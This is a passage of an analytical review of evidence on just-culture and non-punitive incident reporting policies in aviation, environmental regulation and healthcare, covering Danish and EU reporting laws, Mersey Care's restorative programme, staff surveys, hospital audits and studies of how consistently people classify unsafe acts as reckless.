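Reports from air traffic controllers rose 65-fold under the Danish law of 2001, which also covers pilots, aircraft mechanics and airports. Denmark's 2003 paper for an international conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*, gives the wider results after two years.

The aviation authority received 3,617 reports in 2002. About 69% (roughly 2,500) concerned flight operations and 24% (roughly 870) concerned air traffic. Reports about flight operations had risen by more than 75% compared with the old voluntary system, a far smaller increase than the one among controllers.

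Some of the rise may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the Danish authority to reveal the contents of occurrence reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). If pilots' reports also fell by half and were still at that level when the new law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them to about 88% of their 1996 level.

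Reports fell sharply after the authority lost the power to keep them secret, and the account contains no mention of a change in the penalties for mistakes. This suggests that confidentiality matters independently of penalties. Pilots may have feared the press as much as prosecution. Two annual figures are limited evidence, but the timing fits this explanation well.

The 2001 law exempted reports from freedom of information, protected reporters from prosecution, and made it an offence not to report. Any of these changes could have increased the number of reports. The last would probably have had some effect even without immunity, since people now risked a fine if they kept quiet and someone else reported the same event.

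Danish immunity also has limits that might have prevented some of the disputes in the United States. It does not cover accidents, so a case like El Paso would not qualify. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article based on an account by the head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic service, explains that an employer can still retrain a controller, restrict their duties or withdraw their certification, but only to ensure safety, not to punish.

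Danish officials did not measure whether safety improved. According to the 2003 paper, the reports revealed many cases with a potential risk of a runway incursion, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, and the authority and service providers took action. The paper does not state whether runway incursions became less common. It claims a "significant improvement" over the earlier system, but its evidence is the larger number of reports.

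### The European regulation

Since November 2015, European Union Regulation 376/2014 has required aviation staff to report certain events and organisations to analyse them. It also extended legal protection across the EU to people who report, unless they committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In its *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), the European Commission tried to determine whether the law had reduced accidents and deaths.

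The number of reports sent to the central European database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. According to the evaluation, the total stored there more than doubled over about five years, but this is less informative because the total would grow even if people reported less each year.

Researchers estimated the effect of the regulation using an interrupted time series. They modelled how reporting changed between 2009 and 2015, accounting for air traffic and other factors, and projected the pattern to 2019. Actual reporting was well above the forecast, so growth in air traffic probably does not explain the whole increase.

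The method cannot show which part of the regulation was responsible. It standardised the list of events people had to report, extended to organisations that had not previously needed a reporting system, and required voluntary systems for all other events. Each of these changes should increase the number of reports even if staff are just as afraid of punishment as before.

Protection may have contributed little, because many countries were slow to provide it. Each state had to designate a body to enforce the just-culture rules, and the Commission identified 11 that had not. Only seven states had any arrangement with their judicial authorities about how courts could use the reports. At an industry workshop, only four of 31 participants knew of a just-culture body in their country, so most pilots and mechanics probably did not know of one either. One way to estimate the effect of protection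 would be to compare the growth of reporting in the 11 states without a designated body with growth elsewhere.

European authorities also had trouble using the reports they collected. Some said processing reports left them little time for analysis. In another show of hands, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they submitted them. This resembles the Inspector General's finding in the United States, though Europe at least had a central database.

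According to the evaluation, more reporting "may have contributed" to safety and might have indirectly affected the number of accidents, but it is impossible to be certain. The European Commission (2021) announced the findings without this caution, saying that the regulation had contributed to the overall improvement of aviation safety. The increase in reporting supports only the evaluation's more cautious claim.

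### Why the falling accident rate is not enough

Commercial flying has become very safe and relies heavily on protected reporting. This does not show that the reporting caused the improvement, although FAA officials made roughly that argument to GAO. Deaths were already falling before the Compliance Program began, and the FAA had started introducing formal systems for managing safety risks ten years earlier. Airlines also benefited from better aircraft, better training and systems that warn crews of high ground or other traffic. The Commission notes that before Europe had an occurrence reporting system, advances in safety came mainly from investigating accidents.

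The timing is not clear evidence for protected reporting either. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System dates from 1976, and most of the 25 years in which Reason saw no real change in the rate of fatal accidents came after that. This does not show that the system failed, because it covered only one country and the rate might have risen without it. But anyone who credits protected reporting with improvements in other years also has to explain why the rate did not really change during this period.

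Airlines joined ASAP at different times and some pilots left it for a while, but fatal accidents are too rare for comparisons between airlines to show whether the programme prevented them. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year, with a true risk of one fatal accident per million flights. If its pilots stopped reporting for two years and the risk did not change, it would expect two fatal accidents in that time. Even if it had four, nobody could confidently blame the loss of the programme, because chance alone would produce four or more about one time in seven. Modern airlines are safer than this, which makes the comparison even harder.

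Less serious events are common enough to study, but researchers would need to count them without relying on reports. They can do this in aviation because flight recorders can show when an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude, and radar can show when two aircraft came too close together, even if nobody reported it. The European Union is building a programme, Data4Safety, to combine flight data, radar data and occurrence reports. If recorded deviations fell faster at airlines with stronger protection, that would be much better evidence than the accident rate.

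### Polluters that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that discover their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Unlike just culture, it protects companies instead of individual workers. But it covers many sites, and only some of them disclose violations, so researchers can compare those that do with those that don't, which is difficult in aviation.

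*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-audit policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and often involved reporting or record-keeping rather than pollution itself. This casts doubt on the agency's use of the number of disclosures as evidence of success.

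The comparison shows what kind of violation companies disclose, but not why. Companies may not have disclosed their serious violations, which would be a serious failure of the policy. Or they may have had few to disclose, because careful self-auditing could have already led them to fix their worst problems. Inspectors usually look for serious violations, so comparing disclosures with what inspectors find also makes the disclosures look especially minor. Even so, the pattern fits Marx's observation that people report harmless things first and their own deliberate rule-breaking last.

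Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reached a more favourable conclusion in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), because they followed facilities over time instead of classifying violations. They compared how the records of facilities that had disclosed a violation changed with how those of similar facilities that had not disclosed one changed. Regulatory compliance and environmental performance both improved at the facilities that disclosed. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these facilities, and the improvement suggests that this was reasonable.

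The two studies are compatible. A company that reports late paperwork may have disclosed nothing important, but the report can still be a sign that somebody there is checking. Toffel and Short's results are good evidence that disclosure is such a sign, but weaker evidence that it causes improvement, because matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. For example, a new plant manager might order an audit, disclose the findings and replace leaking valves in the same year, but would have replaced the valves even without telling the regulator.

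An agency needs only a reliable sign to decide where to send its inspectors, but to decide whether to offer leniency, it needs to know what companies would do without leniency. Comparing facilities that disclosed with those that did not cannot show this, because the Audit Policy was available to both groups.

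## Programmes judged by discipline, staff wellbeing and cost

Mersey Care, a mental health trust in England's National Health Service (NHS), started a restorative programme in 2016 and cut its disciplinary investigations by 80% between 2014 and 2019. Its leaders also claim to have saved millions of pounds. The published evaluations do not compare patient harm before and after the programme began. Most research on other restorative programmes has the same gap, because it measures how employers treat staff after an incident and how staff feel about it.

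### Fewer investigations at Mersey Care

Before the reform, about 4% of Mersey Care's staff faced disciplinary action each year, and more than half of the investigations found no case to answer. The trust's director of workforce gives these figures in *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, an interview published by MiP, a union for health managers.

The trust tried the new approach in one division and later extended it to all staff. Managers stopped suspending people unless there was evidence of a threat, and they gathered information informally before deciding whether to open an investigation. Human resources staff began the pilot with a decision tree for handling cases. Oates and the unions replaced it with principles that left more to judgement than the culpability algorithms used elsewhere.

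According to the Social Partnership Forum's *When it's okay to tell the boss bad news* (2020), Mersey Care opened 143 disciplinary investigations in 2014, when it had 3,500 staff, and 28 in 2019, when it had more than 8,000. Suspensions fell from 55 to five. The new staff cannot explain the fall in investigations, although most came from organisations that Mersey Care took over, where discipline may always have been rarer. Even if all 28 investigations in 2019 had involved the original 3,500 posts, the rate there would have dropped from 4.1% to 0.8%.

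Some of the trust's other figures are harder to interpret. In *Workforce Race Equality Standard (WRES)*, Oates cites a 54% fall in investigations over two years in which the workforce more than doubled, but the Social Partnership Forum attributes the 54% to only two clinical divisions. In *Mersey Care's Journey to Restorative Just Culture*, the chief executive, Rafferty (2024), claims that the trust avoided 1,972 investigations between 2016 and 2023. That total depends on how many investigations there would otherwise have been. Because the workforce grew by 218% over the period, this depends heavily on how often the new staff would have faced discipline under the old system.

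The fall in investigations is also partly a direct result of the policy. MiP describes the pilot's goal as reducing investigations and suspensions, and a freeze on suspensions will reduce suspensions whether or not anything else improves. The same objection applies to counting the fall in railway discipline hearings as a safety benefit. But the figures show that managers put the policy into practice, which Edwards could not establish for the US hospitals that said they had adopted just culture.

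Mersey Care also did more than drop groundless investigations. If slightly under half of its 143 investigations in 2014 found a case to answer, nearly 70 did, yet the trust opened only 28 investigations of any kind in 2019. Either misconduct had become much rarer, or managers were dealing informally with dozens of cases that would once have ended in a formal finding. Informal handling may well be better for most of those cases. Tracking whether the people involved were more likely to have further incidents would be one way to check.

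### Where the savings estimate comes from

The trust first claimed to have saved £1.7 million. The Social Partnership Forum attributes this saving to fewer clinical suspensions in 2016 and 2017, and Oates includes the cost of covering for absent staff in the figure. In *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), Kaur, de Boer and colleagues estimated the total benefit at about £2.5 million a year, or 1% of the trust's costs. They adjusted the trust's accounts for inflation and acquisitions, smoothed out a one-off accounting charge, and compared the two financial years before the change with the two after.

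| £ million, adjusted | 2014/15 | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 157 | 157 | 143 | 154 |
| All operating costs | 212 | 220 | 218 | 216 |

Salaries averaged £157 million a year before the change and about £148 million afterwards. The researchers converted this difference of roughly £9 million into a saving of £4 million a year, and added about £1 million for lower legal and termination costs. They assumed that the restorative programme produced half of the £5 million total.

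The conversion from £9 million to £4 million looks like a mistake, because the difference between two annual averages is already an annual figure. Correcting it would nearly double the estimate but would not make it more credible. Most of the apparent saving comes from 2016/17, and a year later salaries were only £3 million below their starting level. Total operating costs rose slightly, from an average of £216 million before the change to £217 million after it. The salary figures cover only basic pay, so they would fall without any overall saving if the trust left posts vacant and paid agencies to fill the gaps.

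Kaur and colleagues could trace very little of the £4 million to the programme. They valued the improvement in sickness absence at about £110,000 and the fall in paid suspensions at about £50,000 a year. The suspensions figure is hard to reconcile with the trust's earlier claim that it saved £1.7 million on suspensions and cover over two years, or about £850,000 a year. Paying temporary staff to provide cover adds to the cost of a suspension, but probably not enough to explain a 17-fold difference. The savings on legal costs (£270,000) and termination costs (£700,000) are more plausible, because a trust that disciplines fewer people should spend less on both.

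The study was not independent of the trust. Two of its five authors were Oates and Rafferty, and the holders of both their posts were among the interviewees. A third author was Sidney Dekker, whose work had inspired the programme. The researchers did not directly interview frontline staff and had no comparison site to help judge how much of the savings came from the programme. In a later book chapter, de Boer and Kaptein described the evidence for economic benefits as "anecdotal", which seems fair.

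### Staff attitudes and patient harm at Mersey Care

Adverse-event reports rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. Kaur and colleagues took this as a sign of greater trust, but they had to assume that the number of events had stayed about the same. The rise also began before the 2016 pilot, as did a fall in staff turnover. Requests for counselling went up from 283 to 378 a year, which could mean that staff were more willing to ask for help or that more of them needed it.

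The national staff survey provides better evidence of a change in attitudes. The share of staff who said the trust treated people involved in errors fairly rose from 45.9% in 2017 to 55% in 2018. This is a large rise for one year, but the trust was expanding quickly at about that time, so the two surveys may have covered rather different groups of staff.

Neither the economic study nor the trust's case studies compare rates of patient harm before and after the reform. The closest comparison from the trust's leaders is a chart of serious incidents against headcount in *Restorative Just Culture in Practice*, a presentation at a Dublin conference (Rafferty and Oates, 2023). Headcount is a poor basis for comparison, because Mersey Care had taken over services whose patients may have faced quite different risks. The same slides compare the trust with its neighbours on how many incidents staff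 reported, but not on how many patients came to serious harm.

### Other restorative programmes

A restorative programme at the Gold Coast's public mental health service in Queensland, Australia, offers some evidence about what an organisation does with the information it receives. Turner, Sveticic and colleagues (2022) evaluated it in *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences and quality*, surveying about 300 staff in 2017 and a similar number in 2019, after the programme had begun. The share who feared disciplinary action fell from 34.9% to 27.3%. The share who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly rose from 25.3% to 40.3%, though most staff still did not express that trust.

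Turner and colleagues also examined recommendations from incident reviews, a necessary step towards corrective action. The average review produced 1.9 recommendations before the programme and 3.9 afterwards. Auditors rated a recommendation as weak if it relied on individual behaviour, such as following a new rule. The share rated weak fell from 73% to 61%, and the number rated moderate or strong rose from about one for every two reviews to three for every two.

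The reviews from before and after the change are not fully comparable, because the service had started to review a wider range of incidents. Suicides made up 87% of the reviewed incidents before the programme and 42% afterwards, and it may be easier to find a practical remedy for a near miss than for a suicide. The number of suicides reviewed fell from 34 in two years to eight in one year, but the researchers did not test whether suicides had become less common. Fewer than a quarter of the new recommendations came with a plan to check whether they solved the problem.

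Restorative responses have also entered national policy. *Restorative initiatives*, an overview of five countries, notes that New Zealand included an expectation to offer them in its 2023 policy on adverse events. But researchers do not know much about when they succeed. Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture*, looked for the necessary conditions in seven cases: five from the Dutch defence organisation, one from a hospital and one from an airline. They identified eight conditions and sorted them into three groups:

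- **Leadership.** Leaders have to consider other people's accounts of an event and resist the pressure to look decisive by punishing someone.
- **Room for manoeuvre.** Fear of the press, politicians, regulators or prosecutors can push leaders towards punishment.
- **Involvement of the staff concerned.** The organisation has to acknowledge what the event did to them and give them a safe way to describe what happened.

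At the airline, for example, crews could replay a puzzling flight using recorded data and discuss it with colleagues. The airline agreed in advance not to start any disciplinary or safety investigation. In a defence case, by contrast, a worker warned his supervisor six times that a dangerous load was badly packed, then received 15 fines when inspectors found it. The fines were later withdrawn, but he suffered burnout and left his profession.

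These conditions are still hypotheses, and the researchers call for testing them on more cases. Two of the three researchers had observed or facilitated the events they analysed. The team judged success mainly by whether people spoke openly and repaired their relationships, which does not show that accidents became rarer. Dekker, a leading advocate of the approach, co-wrote this study and the Mersey Care and Gold Coast evaluations, so he had a part in much of the favourable evidence.

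### What researchers know about second victims

A second victim is a health worker distressed by involvement in an event that harmed a patient. The September 2026 review *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* covers 44 quantitative studies of how organisations treat health workers after incidents. It includes the Gold Coast evaluation but not the Mersey Care one, which was published before 2021, the review's starting date. Some studies measured more than one outcome.

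| Outcome | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Staff distress or recovery | 40 |
| Professional consequences, such as burnout or plans to leave | 21 |
| Other safety-related outcomes | 5 |
| Disclosure to patients | 1 |
| Incident reporting or speaking up, evaluated prospectively | 0 |

Staff generally had less distress and fewer problems at work if they felt that their organisation supported them or responded fairly to errors. Only eight studies specifically examined just culture or non-punitive responses, and the results varied. In one study, a better safety culture was associated with more support for staff but not with less distress.

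The reviewers decline to conclude that better treatment caused the improvements. They classed 34 of the studies as cross-sectional, meaning researchers measured support and distress at the same time. Support may reduce distress, but a nurse who is still distressed may also judge her employer more harshly. Most of the data came from staff's own accounts, and many studies did not fully account for other differences between staff, such as how serious the incident was.

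At a US children's health system, 63% of distressed staff who had been offered peer support reported burnout, compared with 75% of those who had not been offered it. Managers and safety teams made about half of the referrals, so the staff they chose may have differed from the rest. In another programme, 26 people applied for outside counselling, but only ten completed both assessments. The median distress score of those ten fell from 30 to 16, but some of them might have recovered without counselling, and those who dropped out may have done worse.

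Support probably helps second victims, since the findings are mostly consistent across professions and countries, but the size of the benefit is unknown. The reviewers may also have missed relevant studies, because they could not search three major databases, including the main one for nursing research.

The five studies of other safety-related outcomes provide little evidence about whether patients are safer. Two collected staff views on organisational learning or safety culture, one modelled changes that nurses said they had made to their practice, and one was the Gold Coast evaluation. The fifth counted adverse events before and after a support programme for intensive-care nurses, which fell from 50 to 33. If the two periods were equally long and busy, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 13. The programme also changed the procedures for reporting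 adverse events, so nurses may have counted them differently.

The only study of disclosure surveyed Romanian nurses, 12.5% of whom said they had informed a patient about an adverse event. Nurses who rated their hospital's safety culture more highly were more likely to have apologised to a patient or family. The study's text and statistics are inconsistent on whether these nurses were also more likely to have told the patient what happened.

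### Disclosure and compensation in US hospitals

Some US hospitals run communication-and-resolution programmes, in which they tell patients about harmful events, investigate, apologise and offer compensation where appropriate. A 2024 rapid review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, lists five studies of this approach. Three found fewer legal claims and lower claims costs or premiums, and a fourth had mixed or unclear results on both. This is encouraging, but the count treats weak and strong studies equally, and the review's definition of the approach also covers laws that keep apologies out of court. Hospitals that compensate patients early may also avoid claims without preventing injuries. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that the programmes'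 investigations reveal safety risks better than traditional responses to harm do. That may be true, but none of the studies in the rapid review measured patient outcomes such as deaths.

### Fair treatment as a reason for reform

Fair treatment of staff could justify these reforms even if they do not make patients safer. A long suspension can seriously harm someone who has done nothing wrong. Staff cleared by Mersey Care's investigations told Oates about mental health problems and stalled careers, and some said they had looked at their life insurance policies.

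The problem extended beyond one trust. *Experiences and support needs of psychiatrists under investigation* quotes a 2019 letter to NHS trusts from Dido Harding, then chair of the regulator NHS Improvement. The letter followed a review prompted by the suicide of Amin Abdullah after a London trust dismissed him. The review found poorly framed allegations, investigations of uneven quality, too little concern for people's wellbeing, and too much reliance on formal procedures.

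This is a strong argument for ending needless suspensions and investigations, because sparing a blameless person is a benefit whether or not anyone files more reports. But it depends on patients being no worse off. If lenient treatment left dangerous staff in place, the trust would be protecting its employees while putting patients at risk. Even someone who cares only about fairness therefore needs a measure of patient harm, which Mersey Care's evaluations do not provide.

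Fairness also has to be measured, and a fall in total investigations is not enough to show it. Oates described Mersey Care's results in a case study about reducing the over-representation of ethnic-minority staff in disciplinary cases, but gave no separate figures for minority and white staff. If investigations of both groups had fallen by 54%, minority staff would have been just as over-represented as before. Patients and families deserve fair treatment too, but at the Gold Coast service only 11 of the 19 reviews had a record of seeking or considering their views, although the programme was supposed to include them.

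Critics can reply that health leaders promoted restorative programmes as a way to make care safer as well as to treat staff fairly. NHS England's case study *Just and learning culture central to improving care* presents greater openness at Mersey Care as support for the trust's efforts to make care safer. Northumbria University's *Transformative learning programme to improve workplace wellbeing and cut business costs* (2020) advertises a course that the university runs with the trust, and links unsupported health care teams to an estimated 11,000 lives that "go unsaved". A hospital that pays for training because it expects to save lives should be able to see evidence that the training does so.

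If the aim is only to treat staff fairly, supporters should also compare restorative programmes with simpler reforms, such as faster investigations and better-trained investigators. Mersey Care had already tried to improve and speed up its disciplinary process and had given its human resources staff more training. By 2015, its leaders had concluded that these changes were not achieving what they wanted, including fewer disciplinary cases and quicker decisions.

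## Interviews, surveys and case vignettes on how just culture is applied

Critics call just culture a managerial slogan because some hospitals say they have one while their managers still punish honest errors. Audits and interviews support that charge at several hospitals, but researchers have examined few, and most of those volunteered. Critics also object to the policy itself, because someone still has to decide which acts were reckless, and people who watch the same act often disagree about whether it was.

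### Survey scores for blame

In 2016, US hospitals scored lower on nonpunitive response to error than on any other aspect of culture in the AHRQ survey, averaging 45%. The score is the average share of staff who disagree with three statements. AHRQ's webcast *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (2016) lists them: that staff feel their mistakes are held against them, that when an event is reported, it seems the person is being written up instead of the problem, and that staff worry about mistakes being kept in their personnel file.

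The third statement is a poor test of just culture. Celeste Mayer, patient safety officer at the University of North Carolina Medical Center, said in the webcast that a good manager should record an honest error even when no discipline follows, because repeated errors may show that someone is in the wrong job. A hospital could therefore follow the policy and still score lower. At her hospital, the score for this statement was usually 10 to 13 points below the others. If the gap was similar nationally, omitting it would have raised the average by about four points, to just under half.

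AHRQ later replaced the measure with one called "response to error". According to AHRQ's *National Healthcare Safety Dashboard*, it covers whether a hospital treats staff fairly when they make mistakes, learns from the mistakes and supports the people involved. The average in the 2024 database was 64%, according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders. The database covered 445 hospitals and about 284,000 staff.

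AHRQ changed the questions, so the difference between 45% and 64% does not show that hospitals became less punitive. The new measure also covers learning and support, which a hospital can improve without punishing anyone less. A sample report that AHRQ showed before the 2024 round already had a national score of 64%. Its data are undated, so it is weak evidence of a trend, but it suggests little recent change. Edwards found that the old score had barely changed either.

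Hospitals submit their results voluntarily, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* warns that the results do not represent all US hospitals. A change in which hospitals take part could hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one. Hospitals could submit newer results in June 2026, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026).

The NHS Staff Survey in England asks directly whether an organisation treats staff involved in errors fairly. Mersey Care's score on this question rose to 55% in 2018. Many respondents may never have been involved in a serious incident, so their answers may reflect a trust's reputation more than its conduct. Other questions concern speaking up. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023), in *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, cite results in which 25.1% of staff felt insecure about raising a concern about unsafe practice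 and 40.6% lacked confidence that their organisation would address it. These figures do not measure blame for errors, because someone can fear raising a concern about a colleague without expecting punishment for their own mistakes.

In 2019, the US Veterans Health Administration began a broad safety programme that included just culture at 18 hospitals, and it extended the programme to another 121 from 2021. The review *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* summarises a study by Sawyer and colleagues (2025) that compared how staff survey scores changed in the two groups.

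| Survey score | First 18 hospitals | Other 121 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | +4.87 | +4.41 |
| Openness about errors | +4.95 | +3.25 |
| Just culture | +0.32 | -0.60 |

The first group did significantly better on all three scores. But its just culture score hardly improved, while the other two rose by nearly five points. Staff apparently saw much more openness about errors but little change in how fairly managers treated the people who made them.

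The first group also reported more safety events. Its adverse events rose slightly while the other group's fell, which could reflect better reporting, worse care or both. The two groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events.

### What Pennsylvania hospitals had written down

In a 2007 survey, 70% of the 118 Pennsylvania hospitals that replied said they had adopted just culture to some degree, and 59% said they had fully adopted it throughout the hospital. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2011) wanted to know whether those claims were accurate, and published the audit by Barger and colleagues, in which only one of ten hospitals scored well. When the agency was recruiting hospitals for the audit, many admitted they might have overstated their progress.

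The patient safety officer at each of the ten hospitals checked a sample of policies, investigations and personnel actions against 13 questions, worth 22 points in total. One hospital scored 20, and the other nine averaged fewer than five.

| What the safety officer looked for | Hospitals that met it (of 10) | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| No discipline for human error unless a reckless choice contributed | 8 | 1 |
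| Consistent discipline for reckless choices | 6 | 1 |
| Discipline that depends on the choice, whatever the harm | 3 | 3 |
| Managers who console staff after human error and examine the system | 3 | 1 |
| Managers who coach staff after at-risk behaviour and examine the system | 2 | 3 |
| Policies that define the three kinds of behaviour | 1 | 3 |

These hospitals look more punitive in their total scores than in their individual answers. Eight of the ten appeared to keep the central promise of just culture, but this earned only one point, while a written definition of human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness earned three. A hospital could therefore have treated its staff fairly and still scored badly because its policies used the wrong terms.

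More worryingly, seven hospitals did not consistently ignore the outcome when deciding on discipline. If eight had stopped disciplining staff for slips, the outcome probably still affected how some of those eight treated at-risk behaviour.

Senior staff gave a less reassuring account of discipline than the safety officers. Ten to 15 leaders at each hospital were asked to rate 20 statements from -2 to 2. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that managers disciplined employees for mistakes that might affect patient safety, and that physicians were treated more leniently than other staff in similar circumstances. The leaders may have counted reckless acts as mistakes, or managers may have punished people informally, for example with worse shifts, without recording it.

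Leaders scored an average of 9.56 on their survey, on a scale from -40 to 40 where zero meant neutral on every statement. The average answer was therefore about halfway between neutral and mildly favourable. The agency described the result as only 24% of the points available, which makes it sound worse than it was. The agency also acknowledged that the lowest-scoring statement was badly worded.

The audit supports the claim that hospitals overstated their adoption, but ten hospitals are too few to show how common this was in Pennsylvania. Some volunteered because their safety officers already knew their hospital's culture fell short, so they may have been worse than average, or more willing to admit their faults. Outcome Engineering, David Marx's company, designed the assessment and helped score it. The company also advised hospitals on just culture, so it had a commercial interest in finding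 room for improvement.

### Fair meetings and frightened doctors in England

Tasker and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers at a hospital trust in the English Midlands, and only three of the 20 had heard of just culture. The other 17 included two consultants (senior doctors) who led investigations into incidents. But when the researchers observed five meetings about incidents and deaths, they saw much of what just-culture policy recommends. Staff discussed events without naming the people involved and looked for causes in the organisation. At meetings that reviewed incidents from across the trust, the chair usually began by explaining that the aim was to learn and not to assign blame.

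Junior doctors were still afraid of investigations. Some expected investigators to overlook organisational problems, and others feared racial discrimination. Four interviewees mentioned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor who was convicted of manslaughter after a child in her care died. Half of the junior doctors and students worried about the effects of an investigation even if it cleared them.

Tasker and colleagues suggest that these fears may not have matched how the trust treated people. No doctor below consultant grade attended the trust-wide meetings they observed, so the juniors had little chance to see how the process worked. Junior doctors also change posts often, and three of the nine interviewed described the first weeks in a new job as particularly unnerving because nobody knew them well enough to vouch for them. Even a trust that treats people fairly may find it hard to reassure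 staff who leave after a few months.

The meetings may also not have reflected how the trust usually behaved. Everyone there had agreed to be observed and may have been more careful than usual, and decisions about discipline may have been made elsewhere. The researchers did not have access to the trust's written policies on incidents. Most interviewees were volunteers, so people with strong views may have been overrepresented. One of the two interviewers already advocated just culture, having served in a part of the armed forces that used it.

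NHS staff have some reason to be sceptical of a new label. Their leaders promoted a "no-blame culture", a "fair blame culture" and an "open and fair culture" before settling on just culture. National guidance then drew on both Reason's version and Dekker's restorative one. Of the three people at this trust who knew the term, one used Reason's definition and two used variations of Dekker's. Tasker and colleagues recommend that the trust agree on a definition. That would make the policy easier to explain, but seeing how colleagues fared after an investigation would probably reassure junior doctors more.

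### Middle managers in US veterans' hospitals

The criticism that just culture is only a slogan fits some US veterans' hospitals better. *Establishing a Just Culture* describes three focus groups with 16 people, each responsible for the broad safety programme at a different hospital. Their senior leaders promoted just culture, but some middle managers continued to punish staff. One participant said of managers, "As soon as someone makes an error, they go straight to suspend them".

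The researchers counted how often participants raised each kind of obstacle:

| Obstacle | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Inadequate training | 30 |
| Inconsistency between executives and middle managers | 28 |
| Resistance from middle managers | 22 |
| A habit of distancing oneself from mistakes | 18 |
| No consequences for people who opposed the policy | 17 |
| Too little time, authority or coordination | 14 |

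These are counts of comments, so one talkative participant could have raised the same problem several times. Still, the pattern is a plausible explanation for why the just-culture score barely changed in the first 18 hospitals, and it fits Edmondson's view that openness depends heavily on particular managers.

The participants' job was to make the programme succeed, so they had a reason to blame its difficulties on middle managers, whom the researchers did not interview. Managers might have described suspensions they considered justified, or complained that executives expected them to use a complicated tool without teaching them how. Some participants themselves said that training was weak. One said that their hospital had never had formal training on the decision tool managers were supposed to use, and another said that completing the training felt like ticking a box.

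Several participants wanted consequences for managers who ignored the policy. This is reasonable, but just culture should apply to managers too. If nobody explained the new rules to a manager, and the manager suspends a nurse as a result, that is an honest mistake or an unjustified shortcut, and the policy calls for support or coaching. A manager who understands the rules and repeatedly punishes honest errors is a better candidate for discipline. The participants' accounts do not show how many managers were in each group.

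### Who decides that an act was reckless

Sidney Dekker's best-known objection would apply even if every manager had excellent training. In *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2009), he argued that recklessness is not a fixed property of an act that an investigator can discover. People can give several reasonable accounts of the same event, so whether an act is judged reckless depends largely on who has the authority to choose between them. In a hospital this is often a manager, who may have set the staffing level or tolerated the shortcut that contributed to the event.

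*Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, a Spanish study by Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (October 2026), tested how far people agree when classifying unsafe acts. The 449 participants were 318 healthcare professionals and managers, and 131 others such as journalists and representatives of patient associations. Each person watched two of seven short animated films of unsafe care and classified particular acts as honest error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness, using definitions the researchers supplied. The researchers compared the answers with a reference classification they had agreed beforehand, after testing the films on 60 other professionals.

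Participants matched the reference in 48.4% of 2,610 judgements. Assigning the three labels at random, in the same overall proportions, would have matched it about 37% of the time. Their improvement over chance was only about a fifth of what perfect agreement would have achieved.

| Reference classification | Judged honest error | Judged at-risk | Judged reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error (1,125 judgements) | 48.3% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
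| At-risk behaviour (1,307) | 24.2% | 46.0% | 29.8% |
| Reckless behaviour (178) | 9.0% | 23.6% | 67.4% |

Lorenzo and colleagues emphasise that agreement was highest for reckless acts, at 67.4%. But participants used the label "reckless" 677 times, and only 120 of those judgements (18%) matched the reference classification. This is partly because the films contained few acts classed as reckless in the reference. Still, when the reference classification was honest error or at-risk behaviour, participants called the act reckless 23% of the time, a mistake that could lead to undeserved discipline.

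Some participants also seemed to use "reckless" to mean unprofessional. Their written reasons included a lack of empathy and a failure to protect a patient's privacy. Neither necessarily involves the conscious disregard of risk that Marx's definition requires.

Professional experience made no clear difference to agreement with the reference, although only 48 healthcare managers took part. The managers matched the reference about half the time, and differences between groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for which film people had watched.

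Real investigations might produce more agreement. The researchers chose acts near the boundaries between categories, and participants judged them alone, without a culpability algorithm or a chance to question anyone. People who had served on just-culture committees could not take part. The reference could also be wrong about some acts, so some participants who disagreed with it may have been right. But none of the films showed a death, and severity bias could make judgements after a fatal error harsher and less consistent than these.

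A defender could reply that disagreement is a reason to improve the procedure. A hospital could use a panel instead of one manager, require written reasons and allow appeals. If each of three judges had an independent 23% chance of wrongly calling an act reckless, a majority would make that mistake about 13% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if the judges shared a bias, for instance because they all reported to the same executive. Dekker's question of who should judge would then apply to the choice of panel.

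Another reply is that hospitals need some limit on what they excuse. In *Balancing “No Blame” with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued that hospitals should penalise clinicians who repeatedly ignore established safety rules, such as those on hand hygiene. Patients have a strong claim to protection from infections spread by unwashed hands. Failure to clean hands is also easier to judge than the conduct in most of the Spanish films, because a hospital can state the rule in advance, make sure soap is available, and count how often each person complies.

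Even clear rules need exceptions. Barger and colleagues give the example of catching a falling patient without first cleaning one's hands. Wachter and Pronovost have a good case for penalties when someone repeatedly breaks a workable rule, but they do not answer Dekker's objection for a single ambiguous act where nobody had agreed beforehand what a careful person should do.

### When the process feels like punishment

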